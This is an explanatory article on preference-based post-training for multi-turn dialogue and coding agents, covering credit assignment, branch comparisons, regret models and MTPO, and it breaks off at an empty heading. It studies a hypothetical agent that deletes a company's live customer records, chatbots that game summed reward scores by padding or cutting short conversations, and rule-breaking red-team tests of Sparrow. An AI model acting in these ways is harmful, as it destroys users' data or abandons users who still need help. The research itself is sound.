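# Collecting preferences on branching conversation trees to train multi-turn and agentic behavior

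## Branch points, early decisions and the problem of credit

A language model first learns to predict text, and later training stages, called post-training, shape how it behaves toward users. Much of post-training relies on preferences. Someone looks at two outputs for the same request and says which is better, and an algorithm then makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. This method was developed around single answers, but many uses of language models now run over many turns. A user may work out what they want by talking with a chatbot, or an agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files and call other software) may carry out a long task. An early choice in such a run can do damage that shows only much later, and whoever trains the model must then decide which steps to discourage.

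One way to find out how a step affected the outcome is to go back and try it differently. The trainer picks a point in a dialogue or an agent's run, has the model take two or more different next turns from there, and continues each version to the end. That point is a *branch point*, and the set of runs that share a beginning and then split is a *conversation tree*. Public datasets with this structure already exist. A *judge*, either a person or another model, then says which version is better. Two simpler alternatives are to rate each turn as it happens and to compare whole runs that may share only the opening request.

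### From comparisons to training

Comparisons have to become numbers before an algorithm can use them. The usual tool, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every output a hidden score $r$ and lets the chance of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

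When two outputs have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. The judge picks the higher-scoring output in about 73% of comparisons when the gap is 1, and in about 95% when it is 3. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a preference doesn't show whether both outputs were good or both were terrible.

A *reward model* is a network that learns these scores. Engineers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. They then train it on pairs in which a judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. This loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The trained model can score new answers without asking the judge.

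Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model $\pi$ on the pairs themselves, with a frozen earlier copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a point of comparison:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is again the Bradley-Terry loss, but an answer's score is now how much training has raised its log-probability, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

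Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) starts from scores instead of pairs. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, a reward model or an automatic check gives each a score $R_i$, and the algorithm measures every score against the group:

$$\text{Adv}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training then maximizes, roughly, the average of $\rho_i \,\text{Adv}_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The full formula also caps the effect of large changes in $\rho_i$ and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages to groups in which nearly every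 answer succeeds or nearly every answer fails. A single bad run among many good ones therefore has a large effect on training.

### A dialogue as a chain of decisions

In a dialogue the model writes only half of the text. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, describe a conversation as a sequence of pairs, each made up of a user's message $u_i$ and a reply $m_i$ that the model draws at random from $\pi$, given everything that came before. In this setting $\pi$ is the *policy*: the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next turn a probability. Everything said and done before a given reply, including the user's latest message, is the *prefix* $h_i$, and what follows the reply until the run ends is the *continuation*, or rollout. The probability of a whole run of $N$ turns is then

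$$P(\text{run}) = p(u_1)\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(m_i \mid h_i)\prod_{i=1}^{N-1} p(u_{i+1} \mid h_i, m_i)$$

Training can change only the $\pi$ factors. The $p$ factors come from the user or, for an agent, from the files and servers it works on, and the model can influence them only through what it writes. The same reply from the same prefix can lead to a satisfied user one time and an angry one the next.

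The value of a turn therefore has to be an average. Suppose every run gets one final score $R$. The *Q-value* of a reply is the score to expect if the model gives that reply and then carries on with its usual policy:

$$Q(h,m) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid h, m, \text{ then } \pi\right]$$

The value of the prefix, $V(h)$, is the average Q-value of all possible replies, weighted by their probability under the policy. The *advantage* of a reply, $\text{Adv}(h,m) = Q(h,m) - V(h)$, is how much better it is than what the model would do on average at that point. GRPO's formula roughly estimates the advantage, using the group's mean in place of $V$.

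Both quantities depend on the policy. A reckless opening has a higher value if the model is careful afterwards, so the Q-value of a turn can change during training even if the turn itself stays the same. This is one reason researchers prefer *on-policy* data, meaning runs from the model being trained, to runs from an older model or a person.

### An agent and a database

This section uses a small example with invented numbers throughout. A company asks a coding agent to clean up its customer records. At step 2 the agent chooses, with equal probability, to work on the live database (A) or on a copy (B). At step 5 it either deletes a batch of records or first asks for confirmation. The company loses customer data in 40% of the runs after A and in 5% of the runs after B. B can still lead to data loss because a damaged copy may overwrite the original.

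If a run scores 1 when it ends without harm and 0 when it ends with harm, the Q-value of A is 0.60 and that of B is 0.95. The value of the prefix at step 2 is the average of the two, 0.775, so A has an advantage of −0.175 and B has one of +0.175. Across all runs, 22.5% end in harm. Eight out of nine of those went through A, even though most runs through A end without harm.

Under turn-level feedback, the judge sees the steps so far and two possible versions of step 2, "open the live database" and "make a copy first", and picks the better one without seeing what either led to. Under trajectory-level feedback, the judge sees two complete runs, which may differ in dozens of places, and picks the better one overall. In a branch comparison, the judge also sees two complete runs, but they are identical until step 2, where one opens the live database and the other makes a copy first.

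People can easily confuse the step that creates a risk with the step that carries out the harm. When records vanish, a judge who sees a deletion at step 5 of the log will naturally blame it. That is partly right, since asking for confirmation could have prevented the loss. But the same command would usually have done no harm on a copy of the database. It was dangerous because the agent had chosen at step 2 to open the live one, which looked routine at the time. Such a choice is a *harmful commitment*: an early decision that makes later harm likely or hard to avoid, even if it looks harmless when made. A trainer who punishes only step 5 gets an agent that usefully asks before deleting but still opens live databases, where other mistakes can do damage.

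Deciding how much each earlier turn contributed to a later result is the problem of *credit assignment*. GRPO with one score per run does very little of this, because it gives every token in a run the same advantage. Suppose a group has four runs, two that use the live database (A) and two that make a copy first (B), and one of the A runs destroys data and scores 0 while the other three runs score 1. The harmful run gets an advantage of about −1.73 and each of the others gets about +0.58. The update discourages everything in the harmful run, including any sensible steps, and it encourages using the live database in the harmless A run as much as it encourages making a copy. These errors average out over many groups, because A runs score lower on average, but that may take a great many groups. Chen and colleagues say reinforcement learning struggles with multi-turn dialogue partly because credit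 assignment is intractable over long runs with sparse rewards.

### Do early replies bind later ones?

Early turns matter largely because models often do not recover easily from a bad one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of this. It divided each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", small pieces that together carry the same information. For instance, a math problem about making snowballs became an opening question about how long the work would take, followed in later messages by the hourly rate, the target and the number that melt. The six tasks were writing Python code, database queries and software commands, solving grade-school math problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents.

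Fifteen models received each instruction in three forms: whole, as a single list of shards, and as a conversation in which a small model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. With ten repetitions each, this came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The benchmarks' own automatic tests, such as running the code or checking the number, did most of the scoring, and a model judged the summaries.

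Performance in the conversations was on average 39% lower than with the whole instruction. Models that received all the shards in one list kept 95.1% of their performance, so the cutting itself did not cause the drop. Laban and colleagues also compared repeated attempts at the same instruction. The score a model reached in its best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, while the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could still do the tasks, then, but much less consistently. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction over two turns was enough to produce the effect. These results came from generous scoring, since a model could attempt an answer at every turn and only its best attempt counted, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper.

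The proposed explanation is early commitment. Models proposed full solutions before they had the necessary information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and later relied on their own wrong attempts. One side experiment fits this explanation especially well. At the end of a conversation, the simulated user restated every shard in a single message. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 in this condition, compared with 50.4 in the plain conversation and 84.4 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. For GPT-4o the scores were 76.6, 59.1 and 90.9. Even with the complete instruction in the final message, the two models scored 14 to 18 points lower when the earlier conversation preceded it.

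The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. However, its models are now old, and its interpretation faces a serious objection.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, do not think that the models lack any ability. In their view an early guess is rational for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies. What goes wrong is the communication. The simulated users are passive: they never object to a wrong assumption and just hand over the next fragment, which the model takes as a sign that it is on the right track. Liu and colleagues split the model's behavior into two parts, inferring what the user wants ($I$) from the conversation so far ($C$), and carrying it out with a response $R$:

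$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

They hold that the second factor, the inference, is the one that fails. Users leave information out of the conversation, so the model falls back on what an average user would want. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone.

The paper's remedy is a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. On four of the six tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 when given complete instructions (the mean of its four task scores; the paper prints 92.7) and 48.5 in conversation. The mediator raised the conversation score to 72.6. A tool that only retrieved facts from earlier turns helped far less. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, retrieval raised the score from 53.6 to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9.

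The point about passive users is sound and limits what we can infer from these conversations about real ones. A person who says "no, that's not what I meant" may well get the model to drop its first guess. The theoretical argument is weaker. By the end of one of these conversations the user has revealed every shard, so the transcript contains the information, and a mediator could hardly recover it otherwise. Liu and colleagues also cite a relative loss of about 60%, which they find remarkably constant across models, as a sign that all models share the same picture of the average user. That figure is the share of performance the models kept, and it ranges from about 50% to 66% in the 2025 data. Besides clarifying intent, the mediator also keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier replies, so its success is at least as compatible with the view that those replies caused the problem.

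Training can also do more than Liu and colleagues allow. Chen and colleagues first taught five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to hold back or ask while information was missing. They then used each model as its own teacher. The teacher received the math problem in one message, while the student received it spread over a conversation that included the student's own earlier replies. Training pulled the student's final answer toward the teacher's. This closed 75 to 100% of the gap between the two formats on grade-school math problems and, with a little further training, most of it on database queries and software commands. The models were small and the tasks were short, with definite answers, but the results show that training can change the habit. Chen and colleagues attribute the habit in part to post-training that rewards the immediate next turn. If so, it comes partly from the feedback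 itself, but their experiments do not test this.

Newer models do somewhat better. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (The Decoder, February 2026) reported that in a retest by Laban's team the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Laban suspected that users who change their minds midway would cause larger losses than the simple simulated users did. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured a gap of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, against 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points on average in the 2025 experiment, so losses can safely be compared only within each team's results.

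Li and colleagues also changed the replies themselves, which the earlier work had not done. In finished conversations, they replaced every model reply except the last with the single word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points because some tasks improved and others got worse. Scores rose by 22 points on software commands and fell by 13 on code, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping. Padding the neutral replies to the length of the originals made no difference, so the shorter conversation does not explain the result.

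They then took 237 conversations where the model had failed or done clearly worse than with the whole instruction, replaced one reply at a time, and had the model rewrite all its later replies. This is close to a branch comparison, with an automatic test as the judge. Of the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 48.4% contained at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Some of that is probably luck, because each conversation offered about six chances, all of them had originally gone badly, and when the team repeated 60 of the strongest interventions, only 43 gave the same kind of result three times in a row. Most single replacements (57.6%) changed nothing.

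The replies that mattered were not especially early. A reply's position in the conversation was only weakly related to its effect, and its distance from the final request had almost no relation to it, so a trainer cannot use either to find the decisive turn. The step where the failure becomes visible is also an unreliable guide because, as Li and colleagues note from earlier work on agents, it may not be the step that determined the outcome. Their replays also kept the user's messages fixed. A real user would have responded differently to a different reply, and a Q-value has to average over those responses too.

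## Rating each turn as it happens

The simplest way to get feedback on a conversation is to stop at each turn, show a judge two possible replies and ask which is better. This requires few replies per judgment. If the model speaks ten times in a dialogue, comparing each original reply with one alternative takes 20 replies and yields ten judgments. Comparing two whole dialogues of that length also takes 20 replies, but it yields only one judgment, and the judge has to read both dialogues to make it. Comparing branches at each of the ten turns would mean continuing every alternative to the end of the dialogue, which takes 65 replies in total, and a real or simulated user would have to answer most of them.

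A turn-level judgment is also easy to use. It applies to a single known turn, so the trainer doesn't have to work out which of many differences between two runs the judge had in mind. The prefix can come from a real conversation, and nobody has to guess what the user would have said next, so the label doesn't depend on how well a simulated user imitates a person. Luck has less influence too. An agent that opens the live database without causing damage looks fine in a finished log, but a judge who hasn't seen the outcome has to rate the decision to open it.

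The best-known early success of this approach was in mathematics. Lambert traces the term "outcome reward model" to a 2022 comparison between models that learn from final answers and models that learn from the quality of the reasoning so far. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues then had people label individual steps of model-written solutions as right, wrong or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many attempts at competition problems. Its pick was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. A reader can check whether a step in a calculation is valid from the steps before it, without knowing how the solution ends, but opening a live database is a valid command that is a bad choice because of what may happen later.

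### A choice at every turn

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) used this kind of feedback to train Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from DeepMind that could search the web. A paid rater read an unfinished dialogue and said whether Sparrow should search. The rater then saw possible next messages, usually four, two of which quoted search results, and judged whether each message was plausible and whether any quoted evidence supported it. The message the rater picked as best became part of the dialogue, and the procedure started again at the next turn. A model also wrote the user's messages, and the rater chose among those in the same way.

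This produced 49,861 comparisons, about two thirds of them between four options. Glaese and colleagues added another 23,412 from GopherCite, an earlier project in which people compared pairs of answers with evidence. Each choice among four options became three training pairs, matching the winner against each of the others. Raters could also declare every option bad. A standard Bradley-Terry comparison can't represent this, so Glaese and colleagues counted such cases in the loss as a win for an imaginary option with a score of 0.

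Training also treated each message separately. In reinforcement learning, an episode was a single message. Sparrow wrote it, the reward models scored it, and the algorithm updated the policy on that score alone. The message could then become part of the context for a later episode, up to 12 messages. If message 3 led Sparrow into trouble at message 7, the update for message 3 could not account for that.

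One of Sparrow's sources of feedback covered whole conversations. In a separate task, raters tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, such as the one against offering financial advice, then reported whether they had succeeded. Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 of these dialogues and trained a second reward model to estimate whether a dialogue contained a violation. Training on the turn-level preferences alone made people like the replies much more but also made rule-breaking more common. The final system, trained on both kinds of feedback, broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. It still followed some rules poorly. Glaese and colleagues suspect that this is partly because many of the raters who compared replies had never done the rule task and may have picked answers without realizing they broke a rule.

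Glaese and colleagues describe a similar procedure that Anthropic used for its early assistant. A person wrote the user's side of the conversation and chose between two replies at every turn. In one mode the person picked the better reply, and in another they picked the worse one to draw out harmful behavior.

Continuing with the chosen reply gives the rater a coherent conversation and yields a label at every turn. But although the data branch at every turn, each rejected branch ends after one message, so if the rater made a mistake at turn 2, nothing later in the data can reveal it. The later prefixes are also unusually good, because a rater preferred every model reply in them, whereas a model in use has to continue from whatever it wrote.

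### Trees whose branches nobody compared

In some datasets, several branches continue. More than 13,500 volunteers built the conversation trees in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) one message at a time. One person writes an opening request, others reply as the assistant, and others answer those replies as the user, so nobody has to write a whole conversation. To rank replies, a volunteer sees the thread up to a request and drags the competing replies into order. In the paper's settings, the target is nine messages per tree over at most five levels, with up to two replies to a message and three rankings for each reply. A voting method called ranked pairs merges the rankings. It sorts the pairwise preferences by strength and accepts them one by one, skipping any that would contradict the stronger ones.

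The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of those trees contain only an opening request. The 10,968 complete trees contain 92,365 messages, an average of just over eight each.

Suppose that one of these trees has two replies to the same question, and that each reply is followed by another user message and another answer. The two continuations could be used for a branch comparison, but the volunteers who ranked the replies judged how well each one answered the question, not what came after. The reward model that Kilcher and colleagues trained on the rankings also scores only the last reply of a thread. The labels are turn-level even though the data are tree-shaped, because the level of a label depends on what the judge compared.

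Researchers could still have people compare the continuations later, but this would reveal little about a model's early decisions because people wrote about 95% of the messages. Where a patient volunteer recovered from a poor reply, a model might not have. Reinforcement learning on these rankings beat plain imitation on some benchmarks but not others, and Kilcher and colleagues think this may be partly because people ranked human-written replies instead of the model's own.

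In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) reverse the usual procedure by continuing from the worse option. Their dataset, UltraInteract, contains math, coding and logic problems with known answers. At each turn they sample a correct and an incorrect attempt from language models. The correct attempt ends its branch. After the incorrect one, a Python interpreter returns the program's output and whether the answer was right, GPT-4 critiques the attempt using the reference answer, and the solver tries again. This repeats for up to five turns, and the resulting tree is a chain of incorrect attempts with a correct one branching off at each turn.

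UltraInteract has about 86,000 problems and 220,000 preference pairs. Roughly 72,600 of the problems use a multi-turn format. Just over half of those were finished after one turn, and about a fifth went on for five. The preference labels come from the problems' known answers, so no person or model had to state a preference.

Continuing from failed attempts suits Yuan and colleagues' goal of teaching models to correct themselves, but each label still covers only one attempt. A wrong attempt that exposes the bug and makes the next try easy gets the same label as one that misleads the solver for four more turns. The later part of the tree shows how long the recovery took, but nobody compared the recoveries from two different mistakes.

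### Early turns appear in many paths

Trees also create a weighting problem. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) encountered it in *MultiTalk* with a collection of written dialogues between fictional characters. The dataset contains alternative lines but no preference labels. For each of 120 opening scenes, an annotator wrote ten possible first lines. Three of these were picked at random, and each was given ten possible answers. This process was repeated for up to six turns, producing 320,804 lines of dialogue.

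A complete tree of this kind has 10 + 30 + 90 + 270 + 810 + 2,430 = 3,640 lines, though the real ones average 2,673. Suppose a trainer makes one example from every line by attaching the path that leads to it, and then trains on all the text in each example. The model trains once on each line from the last turn. But it trains 1,211 times on a first line from which the dialogue continued, because that line appears in its own example and in those of the 1,210 lines below it. The line is repeated this often because it is near the root, not because anyone judged it important.

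Dou and colleagues solved this by computing the loss only on the last line of each path. The earlier lines stay in the context, but the model trains on each line only once. Lambert lists the same technique among the current options for training on example conversations. The trainer "unrolls" a conversation of $N$ turns into $N$ examples, each of which predicts one reply and masks everything before it. The common alternative is to mask only the user's messages and train on every reply.

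Turn-level preferences need the same care. A comparison at the first turn should enter the loss once, no matter how many branches grow from it. But early turns then carry little weight. In a complete MultiTalk tree, two thirds of the lines belong to the last turn and only ten out of 3,640 to the first, whereas a six-turn conversation in actual use has one first turn and one last turn. A trainer who worries about early commitments would therefore do well to give every depth the same total weight, or at least to check how much weight the early turns have.

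### What a preference between two turns means

What a trainer should do with a turn-level label depends on what the judge had in mind. The judge may have compared the two replies as they stand, or the places they lead to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned these two possibilities into formulas. They consider segments, which are stretches of a run, and assume that each step $t$ earns a reward $r_t$ that reflects what the judge wants but that the trainer cannot observe. The *partial return* of a segment is the sum of its rewards. Most work on learning from preferences assumes that people compare these sums:

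$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t \in a} r_t - \sum_{t \in b} r_t\right)$$

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, the amount of value that a segment's decisions gave away:

$$\text{regret}(a) = \sum_{t \in a}\left[V^*(h_t) - Q^*(h_t, m_t)\right]$$

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\left(\text{regret}(b) - \text{regret}(a)\right)$$

$Q^*$ and $V^*$ are a Q-value and a value calculated as if the best possible policy, rather than the current one, takes over afterwards. Their difference, $Q^* - V^*$, is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best reply and negative for all others. A segment's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so it is 0 if the segment has no mistakes and increases with each mistake.

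In the database example, the run is scored only at the end, so step 2 earns a reward of 0 whether the agent uses the live database or a copy. The partial-return model therefore predicts that a judge will choose between the two versions at random. The regret model predicts that the judge will prefer the copy, provided that even an ideal agent would run a slightly greater risk on the live database.

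If every step has a predictable result, the regret formula becomes simpler. The regret of one step is then $V^*(h_t) - [r_t + V^*(h_{t+1})]$, and when we add up the steps, each value between the start and the end occurs once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves

$$\text{regret}(a) = V^*(\text{start}_a) - \left[\sum_{t \in a} r_t + V^*(\text{end}_a)\right]$$

The starting value matters when two segments begin in different states. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One was safe at the start and is now speeding toward the wall, but hasn't hit anything yet. The other was about to crash and escaped with a scrape. If we count only the damage so far, the speeding car did better. The regret model ranks the car that escaped higher, as most people presumably would.

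In a turn-level comparison both replies follow the same prefix $h$, so $V^*(h)$ occurs in both regrets and cancels:

$$\text{regret}(b) - \text{regret}(a) = Q^*(h, m_a) - Q^*(h, m_b)$$

This holds even when the results of a step are unpredictable. The judge's choice shows which reply has better prospects, but not whether the situation was promising or hopeless before the model replied.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge how a delivery van drove on a ten-by-ten map. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the balance by a dollar or two per move. Each participant learned the rules, practiced steering the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed data from people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812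 preferences from 50 people remained.

The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% assigned to the answers people gave. Regret fits better, but neither model fits very well. Stronger evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's position, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

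However, the participants could see the whole map, they knew the payoffs, and every move had a predictable result. Someone who judges a chatbot's third message has none of these advantages. The experiment is good evidence that people who can see where a segment leads take that into account, but it is not evidence that judges can see this in a long dialogue or agent run.

Knox and colleagues also show why a judgment about a decision can be more informative than one about an outcome. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins some amount the other half. The agent should gamble if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A judge who always picks the better outcome will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so the trainer can't learn from any number of these judgments whether the agent should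 gamble. A less consistent judge would help, because the frequency of the mistakes indicates how far apart the outcomes are. A judge who compares the two decisions by their regret will prefer the gamble when the win is worth 11 and the safe option when it is worth 9.

### The case for a judge with foresight

The best defense of turn-level feedback is that if judges look ahead well, their labels approximate the advantage of each reply. The labels then already account for later consequences, so the trainer doesn't have to simulate them or trace them back to the turn that caused them.

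Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, use the idea that preferences reflect regret to explain why the training of Sparrow, ChatGPT and similar chatbots worked as well as it did. That training treats each reply as a complete task and ignores all later rewards. If preferences reflect partial return, ignoring later rewards is a strange choice for dialogue, and Knox and colleagues call it an unexplained decision. If preferences reflect regret, the so-called reward model has learned an approximation of the optimal advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. This reinterpretation is attractive, but they didn't test it on language models. Their experiments use small grid worlds and simulated judges designed to follow the regret model.

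The defense is also weaker for harmful commitments, because regret is calculated as if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and real agents make mistakes. Suppose an ideal agent would lose data in 2% of runs on the live database and 1% on a copy, so the two choices differ by 0.01 in $Q^*$. If the actual agent loses data in 40% and 5% of runs, the choices differ by 0.35 for that agent. A judge who imagines a competent agent finishing the task will consider the choice nearly irrelevant, even though most of this agent's accidents follow from it. To give useful labels, judges would have to know the weaknesses of the model they are judging, and those change during training.

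Instructions also affect how people rate. The OpenAssistant guidelines told volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to consider which reply best satisfies the user's request, which draws attention to the reply itself and away from what it might lead to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could steer people toward a chosen way of judging. Showing participants the calculated regret or partial return of each segment worked well, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which a trainer normally doesn't. Training people to judge by regret or by partial return also worked well on the original task, but on a new task the effect disappeared for one of the two criteria, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant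 only in some settings. A company that wants foresighted labels can try training its raters, but it can't assume that a few lines of instructions will be enough.

### When the scores are added up

To make a policy plan ahead, a trainer might add up the scores from a reward model trained on turn-level labels and train the policy to maximize the total over a conversation. This would be harmless if the labels were exact optimal advantages. The best reply at every point would score 0 and all others less, so a policy could reach the highest possible total, 0, only by choosing the best reply every time. Knox and colleagues prove this in the 2023 paper. They also point out that learning from such a reward is fast, because each score immediately shows whether the step was right.

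Learned scores are not exact advantages, and as with any Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons determine only the differences between them. The scores of all replies to a prefix $h$ may therefore be too high or too low by the same amount $c(h)$, which can vary between prefixes. This doesn't matter as long as the trainer only compares replies to the same prefix. But if the trainer adds up scores over a conversation, the total includes $c(h_1) + c(h_2) + \dots$, and the policy can increase it by steering toward prefixes where $c$ is high or by making the conversation longer.

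For instance, suppose the best available reply always scores +0.2 when it should score 0. A chatbot then earns 1 point in a conversation of five good replies and 10 points in one of fifty, so it gains by prolonging the conversation. If the best reply always scores −0.2, the chatbot gains by ending the conversation as early as possible, even if the user still needs help.

Knox and colleagues found this bias in their grid worlds. They compared agents that maximized the sum of the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, so the mistake is often harmless. In 73 of those 75, the highest total score an agent could earn by moving in a loop predicted which agent would do better. When that total was positive, the summing agent never finished, which was bad in tasks with a goal to reach. When it was negative,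 the summing agent headed for an exit even in tasks where it should have kept going.

One remedy is to give the scores a fixed level. Knox and colleagues added comparisons that included steps after the end of a run, each with a reward of 0, which moved the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way. Sparrow's imaginary option with a score of 0 has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues added a term to the loss that raises the scores of correct attempts and lowers those of incorrect ones, because they had found that absolute scores matter for reasoning. None of these methods makes the best reply at every point worth exactly 0, so some incentive to prolong or cut short a conversation can remain.

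The safer remedy is to compare each reply only with other replies to the same prefix, instead of adding up the scores. GRPO does this if its group consists of alternative next turns, because subtracting the group's mean also removes $c(h)$. Later harm then affects the training of an early turn only if the judge predicted it.

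## Comparing whole conversations and whole agent runs

A judge who reads a complete conversation doesn't have to predict where a reply will lead. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that raters often can't predict this. In their example, a chatbot that lacks the details to answer a question well can either answer at once, which is usually what people want, or ask for the details first. Whether asking is better depends on how the user reacts and what the chatbot does with the response, and a rater who sees only the two replies has to guess both. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but work as part of a bargaining strategy.

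Complete runs also show the mistakes this particular model makes, which a turn-level judge would have to know in advance. A judge who sees complete runs can compare entire strategies, even ones that differ from the first step onward.

### Learning from wins and losses

Lang and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), a training method based on such judgments. The judge compares the final states of two runs. In a dialogue, the final state contains everything both sides wrote. For an agent that calls other software, it may contain only the request and a summary of the results. The judge then can't take into account any harm the summary omits.

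MTPO doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. Hidden scores can't represent a judge who prefers conversation X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the method works directly with $P(x \succ x')$, the probability that the judge prefers run $x$ to run $x'$. Averaging over the runs that two policies produce gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the rate at which $\pi$ wins against $\pi'$. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

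$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. To find it, the trainer needs to know how each reply affects the win rate, so Lang and colleagues define a Q-value with the win rate in place of the final score:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(h,m) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(x \succ \pi') \mid h, m, \text{ then } \pi\right]$$

Here $x$ is the completed run and $P(x \succ \pi')$ is the probability that it is preferred to a run by $\pi'$. The full definition also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

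This definition is unusual in that $\pi$ continues from the prefix $h$, while its opponent $\pi'$ starts from the beginning of the conversation. The opponent starts there because a good policy should win against all alternatives, including those that never reach $h$.

The database example shows why the opponent should not start from the current prefix. Suppose the judge always prefers a run without harm and picks at random when two runs end alike. Against a fresh run by the same agent, a harmless run wins 61.25% of the time and a harmful one 11.25%. Opening the live database therefore has a Q-value of 0.4125, and making a copy has one of 0.5875. If the opponent started from the current prefix instead, both runs would continue with whichever database the agent had opened. The agent would then win half the time from either position after step 2, so the values would not show that working on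 the live database is worse than working on a copy.

With a fixed starting point for the opponent, the trainer can improve the policy one turn at a time. Lang and colleagues prove this with a value-difference lemma that compares an old and a new policy against the same opponent. At each prefix of a run produced by the old policy, we subtract the average Q-value of the old policy's replies from that of the new policy's replies, assuming in both cases that the new policy finishes the run. The sum of these differences over all turns, averaged over many runs, equals the gap between the two policies' win rates against the opponent, apart from the drift penalties.

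The update can then treat each prefix separately:

$$\pi_{t+1}(m \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(m \mid h)^{\alpha\lambda}\;\pi_t(m \mid h)^{1-\alpha\lambda}\;e^{\lambda Q(h,m)}$$

Replies with high win rates gain probability. $\lambda$ sets the step size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull toward the reference model. The opponent in $Q$ is the current policy. Lang and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the equilibrium, but the proof assumes exact Q-values and a separate table entry for every prefix and reply. In their experiments, the current policy produces two conversations for each opening, and a trained preference model compares them. A second network estimates the value of each prefix so that the result can be divided among the turns.

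### A teacher and a car dealer

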